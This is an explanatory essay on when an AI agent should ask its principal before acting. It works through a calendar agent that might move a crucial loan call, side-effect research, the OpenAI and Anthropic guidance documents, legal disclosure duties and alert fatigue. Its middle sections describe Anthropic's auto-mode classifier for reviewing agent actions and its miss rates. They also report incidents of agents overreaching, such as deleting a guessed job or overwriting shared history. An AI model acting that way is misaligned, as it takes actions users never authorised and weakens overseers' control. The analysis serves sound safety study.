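| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The total value to the user rises at first, so early results would make the objective look good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the final harm can be arbitrarily large if improving one thing always comes at the expense of another and something left out of the objective can fall far enough.

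A standing instruction such as "keep my afternoons as free as possible" is more dangerous than a single request to clear an afternoon, which won't take an agent this far. Calls whose importance nobody has mentioned look easiest to move, so the agent would move them week after week.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The person can revise the objective regularly, which works if the agent makes efficient trade-offs and changes the world slowly between revisions. A weekly review would be too slow for the lender's call, because a four-day delay is enough to lose the loan. The other remedy is for the agent to leave everything outside its objective unchanged, so that any improvement in the objective is a real improvement for the person. This is difficult because the agent has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

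### Treating unknown features as locked

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, turned the idea of leaving things unchanged into a procedure in which the agent can ask questions. They describe the world as a set of features, such as the position of each box and whether each door is open. A feature is free if the agent knows it is allowed to change that feature, locked if the agent knows it is not, and otherwise unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the principal says they are free.

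With this default, the agent doesn't have to imagine the principal's reasons. A box might contain something fragile, but the robot only has to notice that its plan would move the box. The Thursday agent wouldn't need to think of a loan, only to notice that its plan changes the date of the call with R. and that it doesn't know whether it may do so.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as is safely possible. There is a carpet it might dirty, three boxes it could move and three doors, one of them already open. The robot first finds out which unknown features could ever affect its best plan:

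1. It plans as if every unknown feature were free. The quickest route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It plans again with the carpet locked. The best route now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both of these are relevant.
3. With the carpet and box 1 locked, it would move box 2 and open door 2.
4. With the carpet and both boxes locked, it would walk around the boxes and open only door 2.

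Box 3 and door 3 never appear in a best plan, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. Four relevant features allow 16 combinations of locks, but the algorithm can skip 11 because it already has the best plan for them.

### Choosing a question by its worst case

Even four features may be too many to ask about, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask one question about up to k of them. Let q be the features in the question and c the features that are actually free. Let u(q, c) be the value of the best plan the robot can safely follow after the answer. The maximum regret of a question is

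MR(q) = the highest value, over all q′ and c, of u(q′, c) − u(q, c),

where q′ is another question of the same size. In other words, it is the most the robot could lose by asking q when a different question would have been better. The robot asks the question with the lowest maximum regret.

Suppose the route across the carpet takes 8 minutes. The route through door 2 takes 10 minutes if the robot moves box 1, 11 if it moves box 2 and 13 if it walks around them. There is also a 20-minute detour that changes nothing. These times are invented, but they show how the robot would choose two features to ask about:

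| Question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Only box 1 and door 2 are free: 13 minutes instead of 10 | 3 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Only box 1 and door 2 are free: 20 minutes instead of 10 | 10 |
| Box 1 and door 2 | Only the carpet is free: 20 minutes instead of 8 | 12 |

The other pairs have a maximum regret of 10 or 12, so the robot should ask about the carpet and door 2. The robot doesn't need to know how likely the principal is to agree to anything. It also considers features that are useful only in combination, such as the box and the door behind it.

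The researchers tested this on 1,500 random grids with 10 carpets each. The algorithm's question was always as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, and the algorithm scaled better as questions covered more features. A simpler method that builds up a question greedily often did equally well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell further behind when there were many more relevant carpets than the robot could ask about. Choosing carefully mattered little when the robot could ask about nearly all of them. These were simulations, so they don't show whether people would find the questions easy to answer.

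### Regret without probabilities

This way of choosing is called minimax regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies it to sequences of decisions when a person's utilities are known only to lie within certain ranges. The paper compares it with maximin, which chooses the plan whose worst possible outcome is best.

The Thursday call shows how the two differ. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best possible result in the same situation, in minutes:

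| Option | Regret if the call is harmless | Regret if it is crucial | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move it | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Leave it | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent using minimax regret would ask about the call. An agent using maximin would never ask about a call like this one, because asking loses 3 minutes if the call is crucial, while the worst result of leaving it alone is zero.

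In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, minimax regret was also a good way to choose which questions to ask. For random problems with 50 unknown utilities, their method found a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50 yes-or-no questions on average, and it could prove a plan optimal after fewer than 100. By then, about two-thirds of the original uncertainty remained, but none of it affected the choice of plan. In a problem about sharing computing resources between servers, the method needed questions about only 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action, while a similar method using maximin needed questions about 68%.

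Minimax regret ignores how unlikely a harm is, so an agent using it to manage a calendar would favour asking about every entry that could conceivably be crucial. It also doesn't fix the zero-probability failure by itself. If the agent never considers that a call might be crucial, the table has no column for that possibility, and moving the call has a maximum regret of zero. Zhang and colleagues' robot avoids this failure because it treats unknown features as locked, not because it minimises regret.

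### Finding any safe plan

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the agent already has, but often the agent doesn't have one. If the principal needs the whole of Thursday afternoon, for example, the agent may have to move something it has no permission to move. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes an agent that asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average.

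Suppose a robot has two routes, both through the same door. One also requires moving box A, and the other moving box B. The door has a 50% chance of being free, and each box has a 60% chance. Asking about the door first takes fewer questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. It takes 1.7 questions, compared with 2.24 for the natural strategy of starting with the feature most likely to be free on the most promising route, which is one of the boxes.

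Zhang and colleagues score each feature by how much an answer about it is likely to help the robot find a permitted route or show that none exists. They find the smallest sets of features that would block every route if locked, which here are the door alone and the two boxes together. Learning that the door is free would remove one of these two sets, and learning that it is locked would rule out both routes, so the door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Learning that a box is free would also remove one set, but learning that it is locked would rule out only one route, so each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about the door first.

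In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, choosing questions by this score or by a more elaborate version of it took nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Calculating the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, while calculating either score was much faster.

The agent could use the same approach to clear the afternoon. Before asking about smaller entries, it should ask whether it can move one that would otherwise make the whole task impossible. If the answer is no, it can immediately say that it can't clear the afternoon. Unlike the 2018 method, this one needs an estimate of the probability that each feature is free to change. A poor estimate would lead to extra questions but not to an unsafe plan, because the agent still changes only what the principal has permitted.

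### The price of caution

With both methods, the agent remains safe even if it chooses its questions badly. Zhang and colleagues point out that they can use shortcuts and approximations to select a question because these don't affect which changes the agent is allowed to make. By contrast, an agent that calculates the value of information can do serious damage if it gets one small probability wrong.

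But someone has to decide what the features are. If the whole calendar is one feature, the instruction to "move what you can off Thursday" makes it free, and the agent moves the lender's call without asking. If each of the afternoon's twelve entries is a separate unknown feature, the agent moves nothing until the principal has answered questions about them. A more sensible list might make meetings with close colleagues free and leave calls with outsiders unknown, but whoever writes that list has already largely decided which calls might matter.

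The agent also chooses its questions to improve its plan rather than to find hidden dangers. If it could ask about only three of the twelve entries, it would choose the three longest, because moving them would free the most time. The half-hour call with R. would probably stay where it was, which would protect the loan, but every other short call would stay too, and the principal would still have a busy afternoon.

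An agent that treats everything unknown as locked may do very little. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues note that a robot could avoid all side effects by standing still, so they also require it to reach its goal. An agent that handles email and calendars would have even more trouble, since almost everything it does changes something. The method also requires the principal and the agent to agree on what each feature means, and it assumes that permission to change one feature is no evidence about whether the agent may change the others.

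### Leaving room for goals nobody has named

An agent can avoid giving zero probability to goals missing from its model by reserving some probability for "a reason I haven't thought of". If it reserves 0.1% for a possible loss of 2,000 minutes, it won't ask about any ordinary call, but at 1% it will ask about all of them.

The reserve is more useful if the agent updates it as evidence comes in. To do this, the agent can define a hypothesis by its consequences, such as "moving this call would do serious harm for some reason". The earlier estimate that one call in 500 has something serious behind it gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.2%. The bank's address then raises the probability to 9%, even if the agent never thinks of a loan. The agent can also ask an open question, such as "Does anything depend on this call happening on Thursday?", and let the principal supply the reason.

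Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave a robot a similar option. If someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, a language model suggests four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". To decide which choices are plausible, the researchers measured the model's confidence in the correct choice in 400 example situations and set a cutoff that most correct choices would pass. If more than one choice passes in a new situation, the robot asks the person, who can supply an action the model didn't suggest.

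The method comes with a statistical guarantee that the robot will succeed at a chosen rate, such as 95%, if new situations resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. It also needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives tested. But the guarantee applies only to the average over all situations. If one call in 500 is crucial, an agent could mishandle every crucial call and still succeed 95% of the time. A random sample of 400 calls would contain, on average, fewer than one crucial call to learn from.

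An agent could also watch for signs that its list is incomplete. In one example from Bobu and colleagues, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want it to carry a cup closer to the table. The robot's model doesn't include distance from the table, so none of its hypotheses explains the pushing well. Bobu and colleagues' method estimates how well the best hypothesis fits and gives the correction less weight when the fit is poor, so that the robot doesn't draw a confident but wrong conclusion.

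Milli and colleagues propose a similar test. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether it can find preferences that would make that order the best choice. If it often can't, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should continue to obey. This helped robots with missing features and didn't harm the others. Carey objects that a robot that can't distinguish two actions may pass such a test perfectly. An agent that treats all half-hour calls as alike could have the same problem, because the principal's past approvals would fit its model well.

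Both tests also require the person to do something that reveals the missing goal. If a principal has never objected to moving a call with R., the agent has nothing to explain. Bobu and colleagues add that a model with many hypotheses can often explain a correction with the wrong one. If the principal had once refused to move a call with R., a language model could easily attribute the refusal to a busy Monday.

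*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes a more cautious agent, which considers a range of models of the world, plans for the worst of them, and can hand a decision to a human mentor. Under certain assumptions about the models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented kind of event, even if nobody has specified which events to avoid. The agent defers less and less over time, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. These are theoretical results for an agent with unlimited computing power.

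A calendar agent could apply the idea by asking the user before it does anything for the first time. Whether an action counts as new would still depend on how the agent describes it. The agent could describe the same change as moving a half-hour call, which it has done hundreds of times, or as moving a call with a bank, which may be new.

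## Fixed rules and separate reviewers

A designer can take this choice of description away from the agent by listing in advance the kinds of action that always need the principal's confirmation. A typical list covers irreversible or expensive actions, messages to outsiders, and changes that affect other people. The agent then only has to recognise that an action is on the list, rather than guess what the principal wants.

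A fixed rule, such as asking before deleting any file, works even when the agent misunderstands what its user wants. An agent that has not considered that its user might need a loan will still ask before deleting the folder of loan papers. This approach resembles treating a feature as locked when the agent doesn't know whether the user minds it changing, except that the designer restricts whole kinds of action and leaves the rest free. Fixed rules are also easy to audit, because a reviewer can tell from a log whether the agent asked before deleting a file, but not whether its estimate of a 0.2% chance of harm was reasonable.

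### The Thursday call under each rule

| Always confirm an action that... | What the rule catches | What happens to the lender's call |
|---|---|---|
| nobody can undo | deleting the only copy of a file | The agent moves it, because it can move the entry back |
| costs a lot | buying a non-refundable flight | The agent moves it, because the change is free |
| sends something to outsiders | emailing a contract to a client | The agent asks, but only if a changed invitation counts as a message |
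| affects other people | cancelling a shared booking | The agent asks, but only if a change to R.'s calendar counts |

The agent can move the calendar entry back to Thursday at any time before the call, but it can't undo a missed deadline. A designer could extend the rule to any action whose consequences the principal couldn't reverse by the time they noticed. But the agent would have to know about the loan to apply that rule, and the rule was supposed to work without such knowledge.

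The rules about outsiders and other people can stop the lender's call, but the rule about other people would also stop almost every other meeting, since nearly all meetings involve someone else. Many designers would probably exempt ordinary invitations for that reason, and the lender's call would then go through too.

Suppose a designer keeps the strict rule, so the agent asks the principal to confirm every calendar change. With the earlier figures, one call in 500 is crucial and moving it loses 2,000 minutes, so moving calls without asking loses an average of 4 minutes per call. Each question takes 3 minutes. The rule therefore saves time, compared with never asking, only if the principal recognises a crucial call more than 75% of the time when asked about it.

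A rule that triggers constantly may push recognition below that level. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of these requests. A careful person would also approve most harmless actions, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after clicking through many requests, and in one experiment people approved dangerous commands.

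A narrower rule that has the agent confirm only meetings with people outside the principal's workplace does better. The agent will ask about the lender's call but not about most other meetings. It will still miss an equally important internal call, such as one with human resources about an expiring visa. As with a list of locked features, the designer also has to guess in advance which meetings tend to matter.

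A spending limit relies on a similar guess about how many purchases would be unwanted. Suppose the principal's time is worth £30 an hour, so a 3-minute question costs £1.50. Confirming every non-refundable purchase above £50 makes sense if about 3% of £50 purchases would be unwanted. If the true rate is 0.1%, the limit should be £1,500.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also give their models general guidance for cases that no list covers. OpenAI publishes its guidance in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026. It writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

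According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the updated Model Spec treats accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences as part of minimising harm. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations and memories as evidence of what a person wants. The lender's email would be such evidence for the Thursday agent.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the previous one. Under the new version, the model should check with a person who might not endorse their own request on reflection. It should consider how they would respond to "overlooked consequences". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may predict what a person would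 decide, but it should not treat that prediction as the person's decision.

An agent that has read the lender's email should therefore tell the principal about the clash. Keeping the call on Thursday without telling the principal would protect the loan, but the agent would be making the principal's decision for them. The guidance is less helpful to an agent that hasn't opened the email, because what is foreseeable depends on how much the agent checks.

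OpenAI also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which users and developers cannot override, to the user level, which a user can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference because of what users could already permit. The risk is that an agent will read too much into a casual remark. A user who writes "just clear it, don't worry about the knock-on effects" is probably thinking of annoyed colleagues rather than effects on a mortgage.

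In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files. This useful test is close to a plain-language version of the value of information. Moving the lender's call relies heavily on the assumption that nothing important depends on it, but an agent can only test an assumption it knows it is making.

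OpenAI doesn't want its models to ask about everything. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) described an agent that fills in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The Model Spec sets out intended behaviour, which can differ from what the models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

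### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should act and why. In it, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argues that they can't anticipate every situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. It considers firm rules most useful where mistakes would be severe.

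The constitution asks Claude to consider the goal behind a request as well as its wording. Someone who wants one bug fixed, for example, probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Likewise, in the case of the lender's call, an agent that notices the deadline should mention it, even though nobody asked about it, and let the principal decide. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what a person "really" wants, and it asks Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

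Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid this delay, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

None of this would reliably stop an agent that hasn't thought of the loan, because the instruction is clear and moving a half-hour call doesn't look destructive.

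### A second model that checks the first

Another safeguard is to have a separate model review each action before it happens. Anthropic built one for Claude Code's "auto mode", which lets the agent work without asking for approval at every step. It was mainly concerned with agents that try to help but go further than the user would approve, and with agents that misjudge how much an action will affect. An action passes through up to four stages:

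1. The agent can immediately do things that change nothing, such as reading or searching files. It can also do anything the user has permitted with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, because otherwise the most damaging commands would never reach the reviewer.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without review, since the user can inspect and undo those edits later.
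3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, a classifier running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier applies more than 20 rules for different kinds of action, including one against changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

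In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Although the user had clearly authorised a cancellation, auto mode would block this one because the agent had guessed which job to cancel. The user may have meant a different job, and the one the agent picked could have belonged to someone else.

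When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the user had said "cancel my job", for example, the agent could show them the list of jobs. The system stops the agent and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so a needless block usually wastes one of the agent's attempts without taking any of the user's time.

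### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage removed nearly all the needless blocks, but it also cleared some actions that the quick answer had correctly flagged. These made up about six in ten of the final misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

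In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, or treat approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

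The value of the reasoning stage depends on how much harm a missed overreach does. Suppose one reviewed action in 1,000 is an overreach. For every 1,000 actions, the reasoning stage prevents about 81 needless blocks but lets through about 0.1 more overreaches. It is worthwhile unless an overreach does more than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. If a needless block wastes half a minute, the reasoning stage is worthwhile as long as an overreach wastes no more than about six and a half hours. Losing the loan in the earlier example wastes 33 hours, so for harms of that size the quick, suspicious answer would be better on its own.

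Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all approval requests, but that it does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

### Why the reviewer would probably let the call go

This reviewer would probably let the agent move the Thursday call too. Moving a meeting doesn't destroy anything, and the principal asked the agent to move meetings. A strict reviewer might object that the agent chose the entries itself, but the agent chose all twelve entries on Thursday afternoon, so the reviewer would block the whole task without singling out the call with R.

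The classifier also lacks the evidence that would distinguish this call, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Even if the agent had opened the lender's email and then ignored it, the classifier would have no information about the deadline. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and what it had read, the classifier got worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's account influenced the decision. When Anthropic left out both this material and the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

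The models that Kim and colleagues tested did better with a few selected facts, and a reviewer for calendars might too. Those facts could include R.'s employer and any deadlines between Thursday and Monday, but some other part of the system would have to find them.

The 17% figure may also make such a reviewer look better at handling unstated goals than it would be. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so somebody had noticed the overreach in every case. If an agent moved a lender's call and nobody connected the move with the lost loan, such a test would not include the case.

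OpenAI combines rules and review in dots, its always-on agents. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences for actions, and a separate check before a dot acts. A user could set a rule to protect calls with the bank, but only if they thought of the bank in advance.

### An agent's duty to inform

Claude Code's reviewer considers whether the user has consented to an action. Lawyers have developed tests for a different question, which is what a person would want to know before the action happens. One applies to human agents. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal certain facts. These are facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know, if

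- the agent has reason to know that the principal would wish to have them, or they are material to the agent's duties, and
- the agent can pass them on without breaching a superior duty to someone else.

The principal can narrow this duty, for instance by telling the agent not to report minor changes.

A human assistant who had read the lender's email would clearly have to speak up. One who had noticed only the bank's address would probably have to mention that the call was with a bank. The duty is to inform, so a notice could satisfy it as long as it arrived in time to be useful.

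The words "should know" matter most for an agent that hasn't looked. In an expected-value calculation, an agent that has never thought of the loan acts correctly by its own estimates when it moves the call. The legal test also covers facts the agent ought to have discovered, so an assistant with access to the inbox would still have the duty if it failed to check a call with a bank that a competent assistant would have checked.

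### The significance of a risk to one patient

The other test comes from medicine. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. There was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because serious injury was very unlikely and she believed most women who knew of the risk would choose a caesarean. The baby got stuck, was deprived of oxygen and was born with severe disabilities.

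The court held that the doctor should have told her. A doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges refused to define a material risk by its probability alone, because its significance also depends on what the injury would do to the patient's life and how much the benefits of treatment matter to them.

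For the Thursday call, the reasonable person is someone who needs a loan confirmed by Friday, not an average calendar user. That person would care a great deal about any real chance of losing the house. An agent that knew about the purchase would have to mention the risk before moving the call, even if it thought the lender would probably be flexible. If the agent knew only that R. worked at a bank, the answer would be less certain, but a 9% chance of serious harm would probably still require a warning.

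The judges also held that doctors don't fulfil this duty by overwhelming patients with technical information or by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. By that standard, asking only "May I move the call with R.?" would be poor disclosure.

### Where the legal comparison fails

A duty to disclose risks assumes that the person with the duty can recognise them. In Montgomery's case, the doctor knew about the risk and the patient did not. The Thursday agent's principal knows about the loan and its deadline, but doesn't realise that the agent is about to move the call they depend on. The agent may not know about the loan, so recognising the risk is the hard part.

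Agents also differ from doctors in how many risks they would have to disclose. A doctor recommending a treatment is already talking to the patient and can mention one more risk in a few sentences. A calendar agent might make hundreds of small changes in a year, each with a remote chance of serious harm. If it disclosed every risk that some reasonable person might care about, the user would soon stop reading. The refusal to set a percentage makes sense for a single operation, but an agent needs some way to decide which of several hundred risks to mention.

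Courts also apply these tests after something has gone wrong. By then it is clear which fact mattered, and judges can ask whether the agent or doctor should have disclosed it. Before the move, the lender's call is one of twelve entries, and the AI agent has to decide which ones to check more closely.

These duties also do not bind the software itself. The commentary to the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent in the legal sense. A developer could still use the *Montgomery* test by having a reviewer consider whether this particular principal would attach significance to what might go wrong. To judge that, Claude Code's reviewer would need to know something about the principal's life as well as the user's messages and the agent's actions.

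## What an interruption costs the principal

In the Thursday example, a question has so far cost the principal 3 minutes, but that figure lumps together several costs:

- the time it takes to answer
- the effort of working out what the question is about and what depends on it
- the concentration the principal loses on whatever they were doing
- the attention the principal has left for later questions

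Declining attention is the easiest of these to overlook. The harm comes later, when the agent asks about something important and the principal approves the request without really reading it.

### Faster work, more stress

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager who has just returned from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. They worked on one set without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes, and they had to respond immediately. The supervisor's questions were about staff in one set and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

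| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

In an experiment by Mark and colleagues, people worked faster when a supervisor kept interrupting them. They wrote slightly shorter emails and made no more mistakes, but they felt more stressed and frustrated. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. People may also slow down just after each interruption and then catch up, but the experiment could not detect this.

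An agent that judged its questions by how much work its principal finished might therefore conclude that they did no harm. Related questions caused about as much stress as unrelated ones, so the agent also couldn't assume that a calendar question is harmless because the principal is already working on the calendar.

Each set took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people get used to interruptions or wear out over a working day. Answering simple emails is also easier to resume than writing a contract or debugging a program, where an interruption might waste much more time.

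### Estimating the cost from activity

The cost of a question depends on what the principal is doing when it arrives. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, estimated it from a person's activity in the office. Their formula is

expected cost = Σ p(state | evidence) × cost of interrupting in that state.

A person might be in a "high cost" or "low cost" state for interruptions. Evidence of that state came from typing, switching between programs, calendar entries, a microphone and a camera that tracked where the person was looking. People priced each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or a pop-up message, by how many dollars they would pay to avoid it.

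To train the system, each participant watched a video of themselves at work and marked the periods when an interruption would have had a high, medium or low cost. The researchers reported results for two people, with five hours of data from each. The system identified the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other. Always guessing the most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. The system's scores are probably too high, because the researchers cut the recordings into two-second pieces and tested it on a random selection, so most test pieces came from moments close to ones it had trained on.

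Using the calendar alone, the system was right 53% of the time for the first person, which was no better than guessing, and 44% of the time for the second. An agent that sees only a calendar would therefore have little basis for predicting how much a question will disturb its principal. It also could not rely on what another agent had learned about someone else. When the researchers applied each person's model to the other person, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than guessing.

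*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the video with a pop-up that asked people at intervals whether they were busy. After several weeks, the models for four Microsoft employees predicted their answers with 70% to 87% accuracy. Training the models meant interrupting the employees, who found the pop-ups somewhat annoying.

A rough estimate would still be useful for the Thursday call. Suppose a question takes up 3 minutes of the principal's time when they are free and 15 when they are busy, and the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that they are busy. The expected cost is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.8 minutes. Asking is better than moving the call only if the chance that the call is crucial is above 0.39%, compared with 0.15% if the principal is known to be free. An agent that has seen only the calendar entry, and puts that chance at 0.2%, should ask if it knows the principal is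 free, but not if it thinks there is a 40% chance that they are busy.

### The effort of understanding the question

A short question can take a lot of effort to answer properly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent's action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. "May I move the call with R. to Monday?" describes the change completely and accurately, but the principal has to remember the loan.

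Programmers run into the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80, the agent acted without asking for approval. Some users had turned approval prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

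*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to have side effects. An agent can take over some of this work by finding out who R. is before it asks the user.

### What clinicians do with alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts people to prevent rare harm. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software displays a warning that the doctor can accept or override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16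 studies and put the figure at 90%.

Researchers often cite such rates as proof of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because they see too many. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because there is a good medical reason to go ahead. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The same overall override rate could therefore reflect sensible decisions in one hospital and dangerous ones in another.

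Overriding a more selective alert can involve a lot of judgement. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied an alert about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down the drugs. Clinicians accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases, or 63%. They overrode it in 60% of cases where the patient had previously been prescribed this type of drug, but in 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken such a drug safely could take it again. The acceptance rate was about 60% in both 2020 and 2024, which suggests that clinicians were not tiring of the alert.

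Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review defined how to measure it, and that review counted alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in how often people respond appropriately, compared with how they responded at first. A calendar agent could watch for the same decline in its principal's answers, but it would have to find out which approvals were mistakes.

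*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per visit. It also describes a hospital where a new system averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, clinicians accepted alerts more readily. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift said they were less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The first group may also have had busier shifts, so the alerts were not necessarily the cause.

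### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people notice a dangerous permission request. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with the company's coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

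Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so having a person also check each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

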